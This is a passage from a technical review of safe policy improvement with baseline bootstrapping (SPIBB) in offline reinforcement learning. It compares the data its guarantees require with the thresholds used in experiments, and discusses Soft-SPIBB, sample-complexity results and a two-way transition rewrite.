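This is four times the 2016 count, or 32 million samples instead of 8 million at 25 states and ζ = 0.1. The entire difference comes from how the option-based proof allows for error in the reward. The reward for a single step is at most R_max, and when V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), the error in that reward fits within the εV_max already allowed. An option may collect reward over many steps, perhaps as much as V_max, so the proof adds a second εV_max. This doubles the error per policy, and the required count grows with the square of that error.

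Laroche and colleagues remark that this factor of 2 may be unnecessary, but they have not proved a tighter bound. Without it, the required count would fall to a quarter and match the 2016 figure. There is already a good case for dropping it on the grid, where a user has no separate reward to estimate if they know that only the goal earns a reward and count the goal as one of the possible endings.

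Even with the factor of 32, the formula is more useful than the 2016 one, under which a single poorly observed pair invalidates the whole guarantee. SPIBB instead bootstraps such a pair, so the user loses the chance to improve that one choice, but the guarantee still holds for the resulting policy.

The planned ζ is also a worst case. Suppose the user sets N∧ at 32 million for ζ = 0.1, and the algorithm then finds a measured improvement of 0.15. The theorem gives ζ = 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, a certified gain. The 2016 formula has no term for the measured improvement.

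The tradeoff is a weaker standard of success. With enough data in every pair, the 2016 formula guarantees a policy close to the best possible one. SPIBB compares its result only with policies in Π_b, and if nearly every pair is bootstrapped, that set contains little besides the baseline.

### What a certificate costs on the grid

On the grid of Laroche and colleagues, the best possible policy improves on the baseline's return of 0.4 by 0.2. V_max, γ and δ stay at 1, 0.95 and 0.1, and the log is assumed to be large enough for the algorithm to find the best policy at every threshold and correctly measure its improvement as 0.2. The theorem then gives these figures.

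| Threshold N∧ | Statistical term | ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| 1 million | 0.565 | 0.365 |
| 8 million | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 32 million | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| 128 million | 0.050 | −0.150 |

The guarantee is vacuous until ζ drops below 0.4, which requires a threshold of about 890,000. Certifying that the new policy is at least as good as the baseline takes 8 million samples of every state-action pair whose probability the method changes. Certifying half of the available gain takes 32 million samples of each, and no finite number is enough to certify all of it.

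The 8 million here equals the 2016 formula's result for ζ = 0.1 only by coincidence. The statistical error per policy has doubled, but so has the margin allowed for it, from 0.1 to 0.2.

The improvement measured from a log could exceed 0.2 by chance, which would make the data requirement appear smaller. Estimated returns on the grid also lie between 0 and 1, so the measured improvement is at most 1, and the theorem cannot certify an improvement from any log with fewer than roughly 320,000 samples per changed pair. Without the disputed factor of 2, the 8 million would fall to 2 million and the 320,000 to 80,000.

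Even very long logs don't reach such counts for every pair. For the 2017 version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues used a near-optimal baseline to generate 12 million runs on a grid of the same size. Some pairs appeared in every run, others once in several million runs, and a few never.

The datasets in Laroche and colleagues' 2019 grid experiments had at most 10,000 runs. A return of 0.4 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 18 steps, so even the largest datasets contained roughly 200,000 steps, spread over 100 state-action pairs. With a threshold of 8 million, SPIBB would have returned the baseline every time. They used much lower thresholds, for which the theorem gives a ζ far larger than any return possible in the task.

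## 2019 onwards: how thresholds are chosen in practice

Because the formula requires millions of observations, researchers usually try several thresholds and compare the resulting policies. Laroche and colleagues did this in 2019 on a grid, randomly generated MDPs and a simulated helicopter. Thresholds of about 5 to 20 worked well there, though they are far too low for the theorem to guarantee anything. The comparison relied on testing each policy in the true environment, which a user with only a log cannot do.

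### The 2019 experiments

On the 25-cell grid, Laroche and colleagues applied SPIBB with a range of thresholds to datasets of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 runs from the start to the goal. They repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times. Their heatmaps show the 1% CVaR, which is the average return of the worst 1,000 policies, for every combination of threshold and dataset size. If that average is at least the baseline's return, then at least 99% of the policies matched or beat the baseline. Each heatmap cell is therefore a direct test, on this one grid, of the guarantee with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.01.

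SPIBB passed everywhere except for a slight shortfall at low thresholds with only 10 runs of data. Higher thresholds made the policies more cautious, but at a threshold of 20 they were still close to optimal on large datasets. On this grid, then, a higher threshold mostly delays improvement until the dataset is larger.

SPIBB's results were worse when a uniformly random policy collected the data and SPIBB still copied the original baseline. This setup breaks the condition that the baseline produced the log. With 20 runs or fewer, thresholds of 10 or below were no longer completely safe. Short logs can't explain this, because a random walk takes longer to reach the goal, so each run contains more steps. Plain optimisation, by contrast, became safe from 100 runs onwards, because a random policy tries every action equally often.

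The experiments on random MDPs test whether the results depended on a lucky choice of grid, since every repetition draws a new MDP. The 2019 paper gives the number of states as 50 in the main text and 25 in the appendix, with four actions and four successors per action in both. Scholl and colleagues later used 50 states. The discrepancy probably matters little, because Laroche and colleagues found in preliminary runs that the results hardly depended on the size of the MDP.

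In the hardest version, the baseline is near-optimal, with a return 90% of the way from a random policy's to the best possible. With a threshold of 10, Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB methods safe in the worst 1% of runs. They tolerated small losses. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy 1, they call −0.5 "still a good performance" and a loss that the theory predicts. The best return averages 0.6 in these MDPs, so a score of −0.5 typically means a loss of at most about 0.03 in return. At this threshold, the theorem allows a loss of any size, including this one.

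They also varied the threshold with this baseline, using the variant that may lower the probability of bootstrapped actions. The lowest thresholds were slightly unsafe, while higher ones were completely safe and still allowed some improvement. With a poor baseline, only 10% of the way up, plain optimisation did better than SPIBB on small datasets, on average and in the worst runs. A threshold near 0 would have been best there, so the right threshold depends on how good the baseline is.

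The helicopter task has continuous positions and velocities, so no state repeats exactly. A neural-network version of SPIBB therefore replaces the count with an estimate based on how many similar situations the dataset contains. For each dataset size and threshold, Laroche and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained 15 networks on each, for 300 runs. Without a threshold, the policies performed worse than the baseline on average. A threshold of 1 was enough to raise mean performance above the baseline, but the mean of the worst 10% of runs exceeded the baseline only at thresholds of about 8 or more.

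The figure of 8 is rather uncertain, because the worst 10% are 30 runs and two misleading datasets could supply all of them. An earlier trial on a single dataset had given stable results from a threshold of 4. That dataset was easy, and training without a threshold averaged 1.7 on it, compared with −0.5 in the main experiment. A real user also has only one dataset and can't tell whether it is easy.

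### What the theorem gives at these thresholds

Take the grid with a threshold of 10, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1. The bound on the L1 error is

ε = √( (2/10) × 24.9 ) ≈ 2.23.

This exceeds the maximum of 2, so it rules nothing out. Multiplying the bound by 4V_max/(1 − γ) = 80 gives a statistical term of about 179, and the measured improvement can lower ζ by at most 1. The theorem therefore permits a loss of at least 178 in a task where the baseline's return is 0.4 and no return is negative.

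The same calculation for other published settings gives similar results.

| Task | States | Threshold | Bound on L1 error | Statistical term in ζ | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25 | 5 | 3.2 | 253 | 0.4 |
| Grid | 25 | 10 | 2.2 | 179 | 0.4 |
| Grid | 25 | 20 | 1.6 | 126 | 0.4 |
| Random MDPs | 50 | 10 | 2.9 | 234 | below 1 |
| Wet Chicken | 25 | 7 | 2.7 | 4,290 | about 30 |

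In Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall, and has to start again if it goes over. The statistical term is larger for this task because the returns are larger, with V_max at about 20.

Knowing that each move has at most four successors would not make the guarantee useful. Replacing 2^25 with 2^4 in the proof would require further argument, and even then the grid's statistical term at a threshold of 10 would still be 115.

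The gap between the thresholds used in experiments and those the theory requires has since grown. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues used a threshold of 3 on a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. At that threshold, the bound on the L1 error is about 234, although the error can't exceed 2. For ζ = 0.1 and V_max = 1, the formula would require about 100 billion observations per state-action pair.

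### Why low thresholds can still be safe

The L1 error is usually far smaller than its bound. A move in the middle of the grid goes in the intended direction with probability 75%, to each side with probability 10%, and backwards with probability 5%. After ten observations, the average L1 error of the estimated probabilities is about 0.31, a seventh of the bound. The bound is much higher because it has to hold for all 100 state-action pairs at once, and for moves that could end in any of the 25 cells.

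However, an L1 error of 0.31 in every pair would still give a statistical term of 25, so most of the slack must come from the part of the proof that converts transition errors into lost return. The proof assumes that misplaced probability can change the value by as much as V_max, at every step and always for the worse. On the grid, the possible outcomes of a move differ by at most two cells in distance from the goal. The optimal policy covers the eight cells to the goal in about ten steps, so being one cell closer raises the value by roughly 6%. Confusing two outcomes of the same move therefore changes the value by about 12% at most.

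A good baseline also helps. It seldom takes bad actions, so copying its probabilities for rare actions does little harm. Laroche and colleagues noticed this in the variant that may drop bootstrapped actions. It beat standard SPIBB when the baseline had collected the data, because actions that were rare in the log were usually poor. When the data was collected randomly, rarity was unrelated to an action's quality, and the variant did slightly worse.

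None of this protects against an outcome that is both rare and costly. The van's bridge is closed one morning in ten, and taking it then gives a reward of −9. The baseline takes the bridge on 3% of mornings. The table shows how often SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would switch to taking it every morning, which lowers the true return from 0.525 to 0.

| Mornings in the log | Average bridge trips | Share of logs that lead to the bridge |
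|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 400 | 12 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 150 | 0.4% |

With 100 mornings, the threshold looks almost perfectly safe only because the bridge hardly ever reaches ten trips. Ten trips are poor evidence about the bridge, which has a 35% chance of being open on all ten. With 400 mornings, the bridge usually reaches the threshold, and the method makes the mistake in about one in five logs. Adding data therefore makes the result worse at first and better later, so a threshold that is safe at one log size may not be safe at another.

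The 2019 tests varied the size of the log, but their small MDPs contain no rare disaster like the closed bridge. The least likely outcome of a move on the grid is one step backwards. The random MDPs have no negative rewards, and Galesloot and colleagues had to add traps to them because the original benchmark has no unsafe states. The safe results at thresholds of 10 or 20 are therefore good evidence for tasks where no single step can be disastrous, but weak evidence for others.

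### Choosing from the formula or from the smallest ζ

Scholl and colleagues both tuned and calculated the threshold on Wet Chicken. To tune it, they tried several values and compared the true returns of the resulting policies, which gave 7. For the calculation, they set δ = 0.05 and allowed a loss of 8, where the baseline's return is about 30 and the best possible is 43. They report a threshold of 1,832,114, but this is the value for δ = 0.95. With δ = 0.05 it is about 2.07 million, almost 300,000 times the tuned value. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because, at such a threshold, it would only return the baseline unless the log were enormous.

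One could also run SPIBB at K thresholds and keep the policy with the smallest ζ. Each threshold then gets a failure probability of δ/K, which adds only log K to the logarithm. On the grid, trying ten thresholds raises the statistical term by 4.5%, and trying a thousand raises it by 13%. Letting the user choose any threshold up to 200,000 after seeing the logged data raises it by 22%.

The correction is small, but it doesn't help, because with a log of ordinary size, leaving the baseline unchanged still gives the smallest ζ.

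Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return fails in the opposite direction. A lower threshold allows every policy that a higher one allows, and more, so N∧ = 0 always gives the highest estimate. On the van's log, that is the policy that takes the bridge every morning. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses a similar rule to choose a policy for how long buses should wait at stops. It trains policies with different settings on historical data and ranks them by the average value that the trained network assigns to its own actions. The four highest-ranked policies kept the buses more evenly spaced than a controller trained online, for given limits on waiting time. That result does not make the rule suitable for SPIBB, where the threshold is meant to stop the optimiser acting on its own overestimates.

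### Choosing on held-out data

A fairer test is to set aside part of the log, compute one policy per threshold from the rest, and estimate each policy's return on the part set aside. This is called off-policy evaluation because the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. A common technique is importance sampling, which weights each logged decision by the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the old policy's probability. To evaluate "always take the bridge", each bridge trip gets a weight of 1/0.03, or about 33, and every other trip gets a weight of 0.

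Suppose the van's owner holds out another 100 mornings with three bridge trips. If the bridge was open on all three, the estimate is 3 × 33.3 × 1/100 = 1, and the bridge looks best again. This happens with probability 73%, the same as in the first log. Held-out data removes the bias that comes from choosing and testing on the same observations, but an action that is rare in one half of the log is also rare in the other.

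Long sequences are harder still, because the weights multiply from step to step. Laroche and colleagues cite a result showing that the data needed for safe policy improvement by importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also tested the method of Thomas and colleagues, which selects the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its held-out return. Its best setting on the grid was δ = 0.9, a confidence of only 10%, and they needed the true environment to identify that setting.

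*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) directly tested such selection in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study trained candidate policies with different settings, ranked them by off-policy evaluation on validation data, and compared the ranking with the policies' true returns. It used ten pairs of training and validation sets, with 10,000 episodes per set. A uniformly random policy generated the data, so every treatment was well represented. Hospital records would be a harder test, because clinicians rarely choose treatments they consider bad.

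Off-policy evaluators also have their own settings. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that users generally need online data to calibrate these, so off-policy evaluation often just replaces one tuning problem with another. As recently as October 2026, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* addressed how to choose among evaluators.

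Fellows and colleagues propose training many models of the environment that all fit the log and scoring a policy by its median return across them. On standard simulated robot tasks, these predictions had less than a quarter of the average error of a common off-policy evaluator.

The van example shows how this could help with choosing a threshold. Suppose the owner knows the penalty for a closure and initially considers every probability of the bridge being open equally likely. After three open trips, the median of that probability is 0.84, so the bridge's median value is 0.84 − 9 × 0.16, or about −0.6. The owner would then reject any threshold that leads to the bridge. This result depends heavily on the initial assumption, because three trips add little evidence. The owner would also have to learn the penalty from another source, since the log contains no closures.

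### Choosing in a simulator

Nearly all published thresholds come from simulators. Scholl and colleagues searched for the best threshold on random MDPs and chose 10, which Laroche and colleagues had also used there. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) compares thresholds of 5 and 20 in tasks where the policy sees only part of the state. It counts how often each action was chosen after each recent history instead of in each state. Galesloot and colleagues used a threshold of 7 on Wet Chicken and 3 on their other three tasks.

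These numbers are close, which is some reason to borrow them. A count has no units, so it doesn't need rescaling when the rewards change. The main alternative in these studies lowers the reward of an action by κ/√N, where N is the action's count. The best κ varies far more than the count thresholds do. Laroche and colleagues found that 0.003 worked on the grid, while 0.002 had almost no effect and 0.004 kept the policy away from the goal. Scholl and colleagues chose 0.05 for the random MDPs and 2 for Wet Chicken.

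All these searches scored the policies in the true environment. Laroche and colleagues note in a checklist at the end of their paper that they therefore needed no validation set. Testing in the true environment is a sound way to find out whether safe low thresholds exist, but a user can't repeat it. Anyone who could measure the true return of every candidate policy could deploy the best one without SPIBB or a threshold.

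*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier work and shows that many offline reinforcement learning papers tuned their methods through extensive online evaluation, often without documenting it. The paper proposes reporting how good the selected policy is after a stated number of trial episodes, including zero. SPIBB is meant for users who can't run trials, so the fair comparison would be between thresholds fixed before any trial.

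Users without the true environment can build a simulator, run the baseline in it to generate many logs of the right size, and look for the lowest threshold whose worst runs still match the baseline. The estimated MDP is already available as a simulator, but it contains the same errors as the log. In the van's estimated MDP the bridge is always open, so no simulated log contains a closure, and N∧ = 0 appears both safe and optimal.

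The simulator therefore has to include bad outcomes that the log doesn't show. If the van's owner adds closures on one morning in ten at a reward of −9, the simulation reproduces the 19% failure rate at 400 mornings, which rules out a threshold of 10. A threshold of 61 would keep the chance of wrongly switching to the bridge below 5% for logs of any length. That is far above the usual 5 to 20 but far below the millions the formula gives. However, this threshold depends on the assumed closures. If they are ten times rarer and about ten times as bad, there is a 54% chance that 61 trips in a row include no closure, and SPIBB would then send the van over the bridge every morning.

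## 2019 to 2022: bounding the error in values instead of transition probabilities

SPIBB's proof requires accurate estimates of every next-state probability, but the algorithm uses those probabilities only to average the values of the next states. That average can be accurate even when the individual probabilities are not. Bounding the error in the average removes 2^|S| from the required count, as long as the values don't depend on the logged data. The main difficulty is that the values SPIBB optimises do depend on it.

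### One average per state-action pair

Take one state-action pair and a value function V chosen before anyone looks at the log. Each of the pair's N visits led to some next state s′, and so produced a number V(s′) between −V_max and V_max. The estimated MDP uses the average of these N numbers, and the true MDP uses their expected value. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference using only the range of the numbers, so it makes no difference how many states they came from. Allowing for errors in both directions and for all |S||A| pairs gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

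error in the average ≤ V_max · √( (2/N) · log(2|S||A|/δ) ).

The L1 bound gives the same expression with 2^|S| inside the logarithm. With four actions and δ = 0.1, the two logarithms compare as follows.

| States | Logarithm for all next-state probabilities | Logarithm for one fixed value function |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.9 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 704.4 | 11.3 |

If SPIBB could use the smaller logarithm, its threshold for ζ = 0.1 would fall from 100 million to 11.5 million at 100 states, and from 900 million to 14 million at 1,000 states. The threshold would still be in the millions because the factor in front of the logarithm would remain 1.28 million in this setting.

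### Values that come from the same log

If someone chooses V after seeing the log, assigning +1 to every next state whose observed frequency is above its true probability and −1 to every one whose frequency is below it, the error in the average of V equals the L1 error. With 100 equally likely next states and 100 samples, this error averages 0.73, compared with 0.08 when V assigns +1 to half of the states and −1 to the others in advance. Weissman's bound contains 2^|S| because it covers every way of assigning +1 or −1 to the next states.

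SPIBB's threshold can shift the values in this harmful direction. Suppose a van's orders come from the east or the west of a city with equal probability. Each district has a smooth road that always earns 1 and a rough road that always earns 0, and the baseline picks between them at random. The log covers 20 mornings, 12 in the east and 8 in the west, and each district's trips are split evenly between its two roads. With a threshold of 5, the eastern roads have enough data (six trips each) but the western roads do not (four each). SPIBB therefore always takes the smooth road in the east, for a value of 1, and copies the baseline in the west, for a value of 0.5.

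The estimated return is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the true return is 0.75. The east has the higher value because it came up more often than expected. With 8 eastern mornings and 12 western ones, the west would have the higher value, and the estimate would again be 0.8. If the values had been fixed at 1 for the east and 0.5 for the west, the second log would have given an estimate of 0.7, and the two errors, +0.05 and −0.05, would have cancelled out.

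### Using the baseline's own values

The baseline exists before the log does, so its true value function cannot depend on the log. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, base a guarantee on this. Let Q_b(s, a) be the true return from taking action a in state s and following the baseline afterwards. A standard identity expresses the gain of any policy π over the baseline through Q_b alone. At each step of a run under π, in whatever state s the run has reached, add up

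Σ_a ( π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ) · Q_b(s, a).

The expected discounted sum of these terms is exactly ρ(π) − ρ(π_b). The sum does not involve the new policy's value function, so only the estimate of Q_b has to be accurate, and choosing π using the log does no harm.

Their method, Soft-SPIBB, has no count threshold. Each state instead has an error budget, written β here, and the new policy must satisfy

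Σ_a e(s, a) · | π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) | ≤ β, where e(s, a) = √( (2/N(s, a)) · log(2|S||A|/δ) ).

Changing the probability of a rarely observed action uses more of the budget. Ordinary SPIBB is the special case where e is infinite for bootstrapped pairs and β/2 for all others.

The theorem also requires the new policy to be "advantageous", meaning that in every state it scores at least as well as the baseline under the estimated Q_b. The estimated part of each term in the sum is then never negative. The error in each term is at most βV_max, so the discounted errors sum to at most βV_max/(1 − γ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is therefore worse than the baseline by no more than this amount.

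On the 25-cell grid, with V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, a permitted loss of 0.1 gives a budget of β = 0.005. With ten observations of each of two actions, the method may move 0.2% of probability from one to the other. It may move 6% with 10,000 observations of each, 64% with a million, and all of it with 2.4 million. SPIBB's formula requires 32 million before it permits any change. With 100 states, moving all of the probability takes 2.9 million observations under the new bound and 100 million under the old one.

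This theorem can only limit a loss, because its proof discards the estimated gain. *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Scholl, 2021) recovers part of that gain. Every run visits its initial state at least once, so the estimated gain in that state can be added to the bound. If that gain were large enough, the bound would certify an improvement.

The requirement to be advantageous is more restrictive. A single round of policy improvement meets it because that round uses the baseline's values. Later rounds use the improved policy's values, so they may choose an action that is good only because the improved policy makes a better decision later. Under the baseline's values, that action can be worse than the baseline's own choice. Nadjahi and colleagues call the requirement a strong constraint that makes the solutions conservative. In their random MDPs, the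 one-round version was no safer in practice than the full algorithm and did worse on large datasets.

### Why the soft guarantee does not cover the full algorithm

Nadjahi and colleagues prove a second theorem for the full algorithm. It uses the L1 error again, so the logarithm again contains 2^|S|, and its error term grows with the cube of the horizon. It also assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. For every state-action pair, the average of e over the pairs that follow under the baseline must be at most κ times the pair's own e, for some constant κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, this allows growth of about 5% per step.

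Scholl and colleagues show that a very simple MDP violates this assumption. If an action leads to one of two final states with equal probability, a log with 100 such moves contains about 50 visits to each final state. Since e is proportional to 1/√N, it grows by a factor of about √2 after the move, so the assumption fails for every γ above about 0.707. With enough successors, it fails for any γ above 0. Splitting visits among actions has the same effect. If the baseline picks evenly among four actions in a state, each gets a quarter of the visits, which doubles e.

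The assumption also fails on the random MDPs that Nadjahi and colleagues used as a benchmark. Scholl and colleagues found no discount factor above 0.6 for which any baseline and dataset satisfied it for every state-action pair. One cause is that e is infinite for a pair that never occurs in the log, so a single unseen pair that the baseline could reach breaks the assumption. Scholl and colleagues removed this cause by setting e to 2, the largest possible L1 error, for such pairs. With γ = 0.95, at least 30 of the 200 pairs still violated the assumption, even with 10,000 runs of data, five times the largest dataset in the original experiments.

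The first theorem has a gap as well. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the baseline's value in the estimated MDP, but the inequality applies only to averages of independent numbers, and this value is the solution to equations that link all the estimated transitions. Scholl and colleagues replace this value with the average of the returns that followed logged visits to the state-action pair. They also replace V_max with a bound on the return of any single run, which can be larger than any expected return. These returns must be independent, so an analyst can use only one visit to each pair per run. In a task that never ends, the visits must be far enough apart for discounting to make the overlap between returns negligible.

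Scholl and colleagues tested the corrected method on Wet Chicken, the boat task, allowing a loss of up to 8 from a baseline return of 29.5. With a million steps of data, the worst 1% of policies had an average return of 32.1. An error function that uses the observed variance of the returns raised this to 35.4; the best possible return is 43.1. The loss never exceeded the permitted amount in 10,000 repetitions. SPIBB's count threshold for the same permitted loss is about 2 million, so it could only have returned the baseline. Bounding values instead of probabilities therefore made a practical difference here, although a million steps is still a lot of data for a river with 25 positions.

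The guarantee does not explain the good results of the original method. Nadjahi and colleagues tuned the budget for performance and chose 2. Scholl points out that, with γ = 0.95, a budget of 2 permits a loss of 20 in a task whose returns all lie between 0 and 1. The published code also appears to set δ = 1, which makes the confidence level 1 − δ zero.

### How the required data really grows with the number of states

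Other researchers asked how much data any method needs to find a nearly optimal policy. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, assume access to a sampler that returns N independent next states for every state-action pair. They then solve the estimated MDP by plain optimisation. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the result is within ζ of the best policy if every pair has

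N = cγ · log( c|S||A|/((1 − γ)δ) ) / ( (1 − γ)³ζ² )

samples, where c is a constant that they do not specify. The required count per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The total over all pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, whereas SPIBB's total grows with the square of the number of states. For ζ up to 1, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. As Agarwal and colleagues recount, Azar and colleagues had reached the same rate in 2013, but only for datasets of at least about |S|²|A| samples, which is the number of transition probabilities in the model.

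Agarwal and colleagues had to deal with the dependence between the values and the data, which comes mainly from loops when every pair has the same number of samples. The data from a state s affects the estimated value of s, which affects the value of every state that can lead back to s. To break the loop, they consider a copy of the estimated MDP in which s is a dead end with a fixed value u. No value in this copy depends on the data from s, so a bound for fixed values applies. If u equals the estimated value of s, all the values in the copy are the same as in the original.

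Nobody knows the right u in advance, but a close guess is enough, because changing u changes the other values by at most the same amount. The proof therefore covers about 1/(1 − γ)² evenly spaced guesses. For γ = 0.95 that is 400 guesses, which add 6 to the logarithm. With 100 states, the L1 bound has to cover 2^100 sets, which add 69.

Their paper also contains a simpler bound for the value of a policy fixed in advance. The true value function of such a policy does not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies at every step, and the errors add up over the horizon. Agarwal and colleagues use this bound for the optimal policy, but the same steps work for the baseline and would close the gap in the first theorem of Nadjahi and colleagues without bringing back 2^|S|. However, the error would be γ/(1 − γ) times larger, or 19 times at γ = 0.95, which would require 361 times as many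 samples to offset. In the worst case, the error would also depend on the least observed pair anywhere in the model.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show when the extra factor of |S| is unavoidable. They study runs of a fixed length H and ask how much data it takes to estimate the values of all policies accurately at once. Any method that estimates the transition probabilities needs a factor of |S| more data for this than for finding a good policy. In a two-step run, for example, a policy can choose whether to earn 1 or 0 in each state it reaches after the first step. Some policy earns 1 in exactly the states that are too frequent in the data, and the error in its value is half the L1 error in the estimated probabilities. For policies that are close to optimal in the estimated MDP, Yin and Wang prove a bound without the factor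 of |S|.

These results assume that the log covers every pair well enough. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, require good coverage only where the optimal policy goes. Their algorithm lowers the estimated value of each action by a penalty that shrinks as its count rises. The total number of samples it needs is proportional to

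|S| · C / ( (1 − γ)³ζ² ),

apart from logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio, over all pairs, between how often the optimal policy visits a pair and how often the pair occurs in the log. They also prove a matching lower bound. The total can be far smaller than the number of transition probabilities, so good decisions are possible even when the estimated model as a whole is badly wrong.

### Comparing the horizon exponents

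The table compares the results for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so V_max equals the horizon 1/(1 − γ). With an exponent of 4, doubling the horizon multiplies the required samples by 16.

| Result | What it covers | Growth per pair with the number of states | Horizon exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | every policy in Π_b | linear | 4 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, simple bound | one policy fixed in advance | logarithmic | 4 |
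| Agarwal and colleagues, main theorem | near-optimal policies | logarithmic | 3 |
| Yin and Wang, all policies | every policy | linear | 3 |
| Yin and Wang, restricted | near-optimal policies | logarithmic | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | the policy their algorithm returns | logarithmic, on average | 3 |

Yin and Wang count whole runs and obtain an exponent of 2, which becomes 3 when one counts the H steps in each run.

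The exponent falls from 4 to 3 when the bound uses the variance of the next state's value instead of its range. This saves one factor of the horizon, or 20 at γ = 0.95. Hoeffding's inequality allows that value to vary across its full range at every step. But the return of a whole run also stays within a fixed range, so the outcome cannot be that uncertain at every step.

These rates describe how the requirement grows, but they don't help set a threshold because the constants in the proofs are enormous. Li and colleagues state theirs, which is about 3 million. For 25 states, C = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and 90% confidence, their theorem requires about 2.7 quadrillion samples in total. In the same setting, SPIBB's formula requires 12.8 billion per pair, or about 1.3 trillion over 100 pairs. SPIBB has the worse rate but requires about 2,000 times less data here. Li and colleagues' lower bound, with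 its constant included, shows only that some problems of this size need more than about 800 samples, so the true requirement could be anywhere between the lower and upper bounds.

### Which assumptions SPIBB's setting breaks

SPIBB's data comes from runs of the baseline, so the samples are not independent draws with a count chosen for each pair. This dependence affects more than the logarithm. In the example with two districts, replacing the depot with a dead end would not remove it. The values of the east and the west would still be 1 and 0.5, because the number of mornings in each district determined which roads reached the threshold. Using half of the log to decide which pairs to bootstrap and the other half to estimate the transitions would remove this particular dependence, but it would leave less data for each task.

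Yin and Wang do allow data from whole runs, but the number of runs they require is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest pair in the log. A single rarely taken action can therefore determine the requirement, as in the 2016 formula. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, rare actions that the optimal policy does not use do not increase the data requirement. But if the optimal policy uses an action that never occurs in the log, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, while SPIBB's guarantee relative to the baseline still holds.

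The other obstacle is that SPIBB's policy is usually not close to optimal in the estimated MDP, because it copies the baseline wherever data is scarce. Yin and Wang's restricted bound covers only policies whose estimated value is within √(H/|S|) of the best. With 20-step runs and 1,000 states, that margin is 0.14, while the return can reach 20. They note that a bound for all policies would be enough to evaluate a policy chosen by safe policy improvement, but that bound has the extra factor of |S|.

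Their lower bound does not prove that SPIBB needs this factor. SPIBB's proof covers every policy in Π_b, but the algorithm returns only the one with the highest estimated return. A proof about that policy alone might avoid the factor, as the proofs for near-optimal policies do. Such a proof would have to handle bootstrapped pairs with hardly any data and a set Π_b that depends on the log.

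## 2023: rewriting each transition as a series of two-way choices

Wienhöft and colleagues found another way to remove 2^|S| from SPIBB's threshold. They kept the L1 error but measured it in a transformed model where each action has at most two possible outcomes. Weissman's bound then has to cover 2² = 4 sets of next states instead of 2^|S|. The new model has many more state-action pairs, but the threshold grows only logarithmically with their number.

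The change replaces one question with several yes-or-no questions. For example, the question of which of four cells a move ends in can be split into three: whether it ends in the first cell, if not, whether it ends in the second, and if not, whether it ends in the third.

### Adding auxiliary states

Take a state-action pair (s, a) with k possible next states s₁, …, s_k and probabilities p₁, …, p_k. If k is 1 or 2, nothing changes. Otherwise the construction adds k − 2 auxiliary states, x₂ to x_{k−1}, which belong to this pair alone. Taking action a in state s now leads to s₁ with probability p₁ and to x₂ with probability 1 − p₁. From an auxiliary state xᵢ, the process moves to sᵢ with probability

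pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_k).

This is the probability of ending in sᵢ, given that the process has not ended in any earlier state on the list. If it doesn't move to sᵢ, it continues to xᵢ₊₁, or to s_k if xᵢ is the last auxiliary state.

To end in s₃, for example, the process has to pass over s₁ and s₂ first. The probability of this is

(1 − p₁) · (1 − p₁ − p₂)/(1 − p₁) · p₃/(1 − p₁ − p₂) = p₃,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The same cancellation works for every state on the list, so the original transition probabilities stay the same.

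The returns must also stay the same. Auxiliary states therefore have only one action, τ, so a policy has no choice to make there. They give no reward and have a discount factor of 1, so only moves out of the original states are discounted by γ.

The list needs k − 2 auxiliary states whatever its order, and a balanced tree of two-way choices needs the same number. Wienhöft and colleagues point out that Richard Mayr and Eric Munday had used such trees in other work on MDPs.

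### A four-way move on the grid

A move in the middle of the 25-cell grid leads to the intended, left, right and back cells with probabilities of 0.75, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. Rewriting it as two-way choices requires two auxiliary states. Suppose the log contains 40 such moves, of which 28 went as intended, 5 went left, 4 went right and 3 went backwards.

| Choice | True probabilities | Logged outcomes | Observed frequencies |
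|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: intended cell or x₂ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 28 and 12 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| At x₂: left cell or x₃ | 0.40 and 0.60 | 5 and 7 | 0.42 and 0.58 |
| At x₃: right cell or back cell | 0.67 and 0.33 | 4 and 3 | 0.57 and 0.43 |

The probability of going backwards is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.33 = 0.05, as before.

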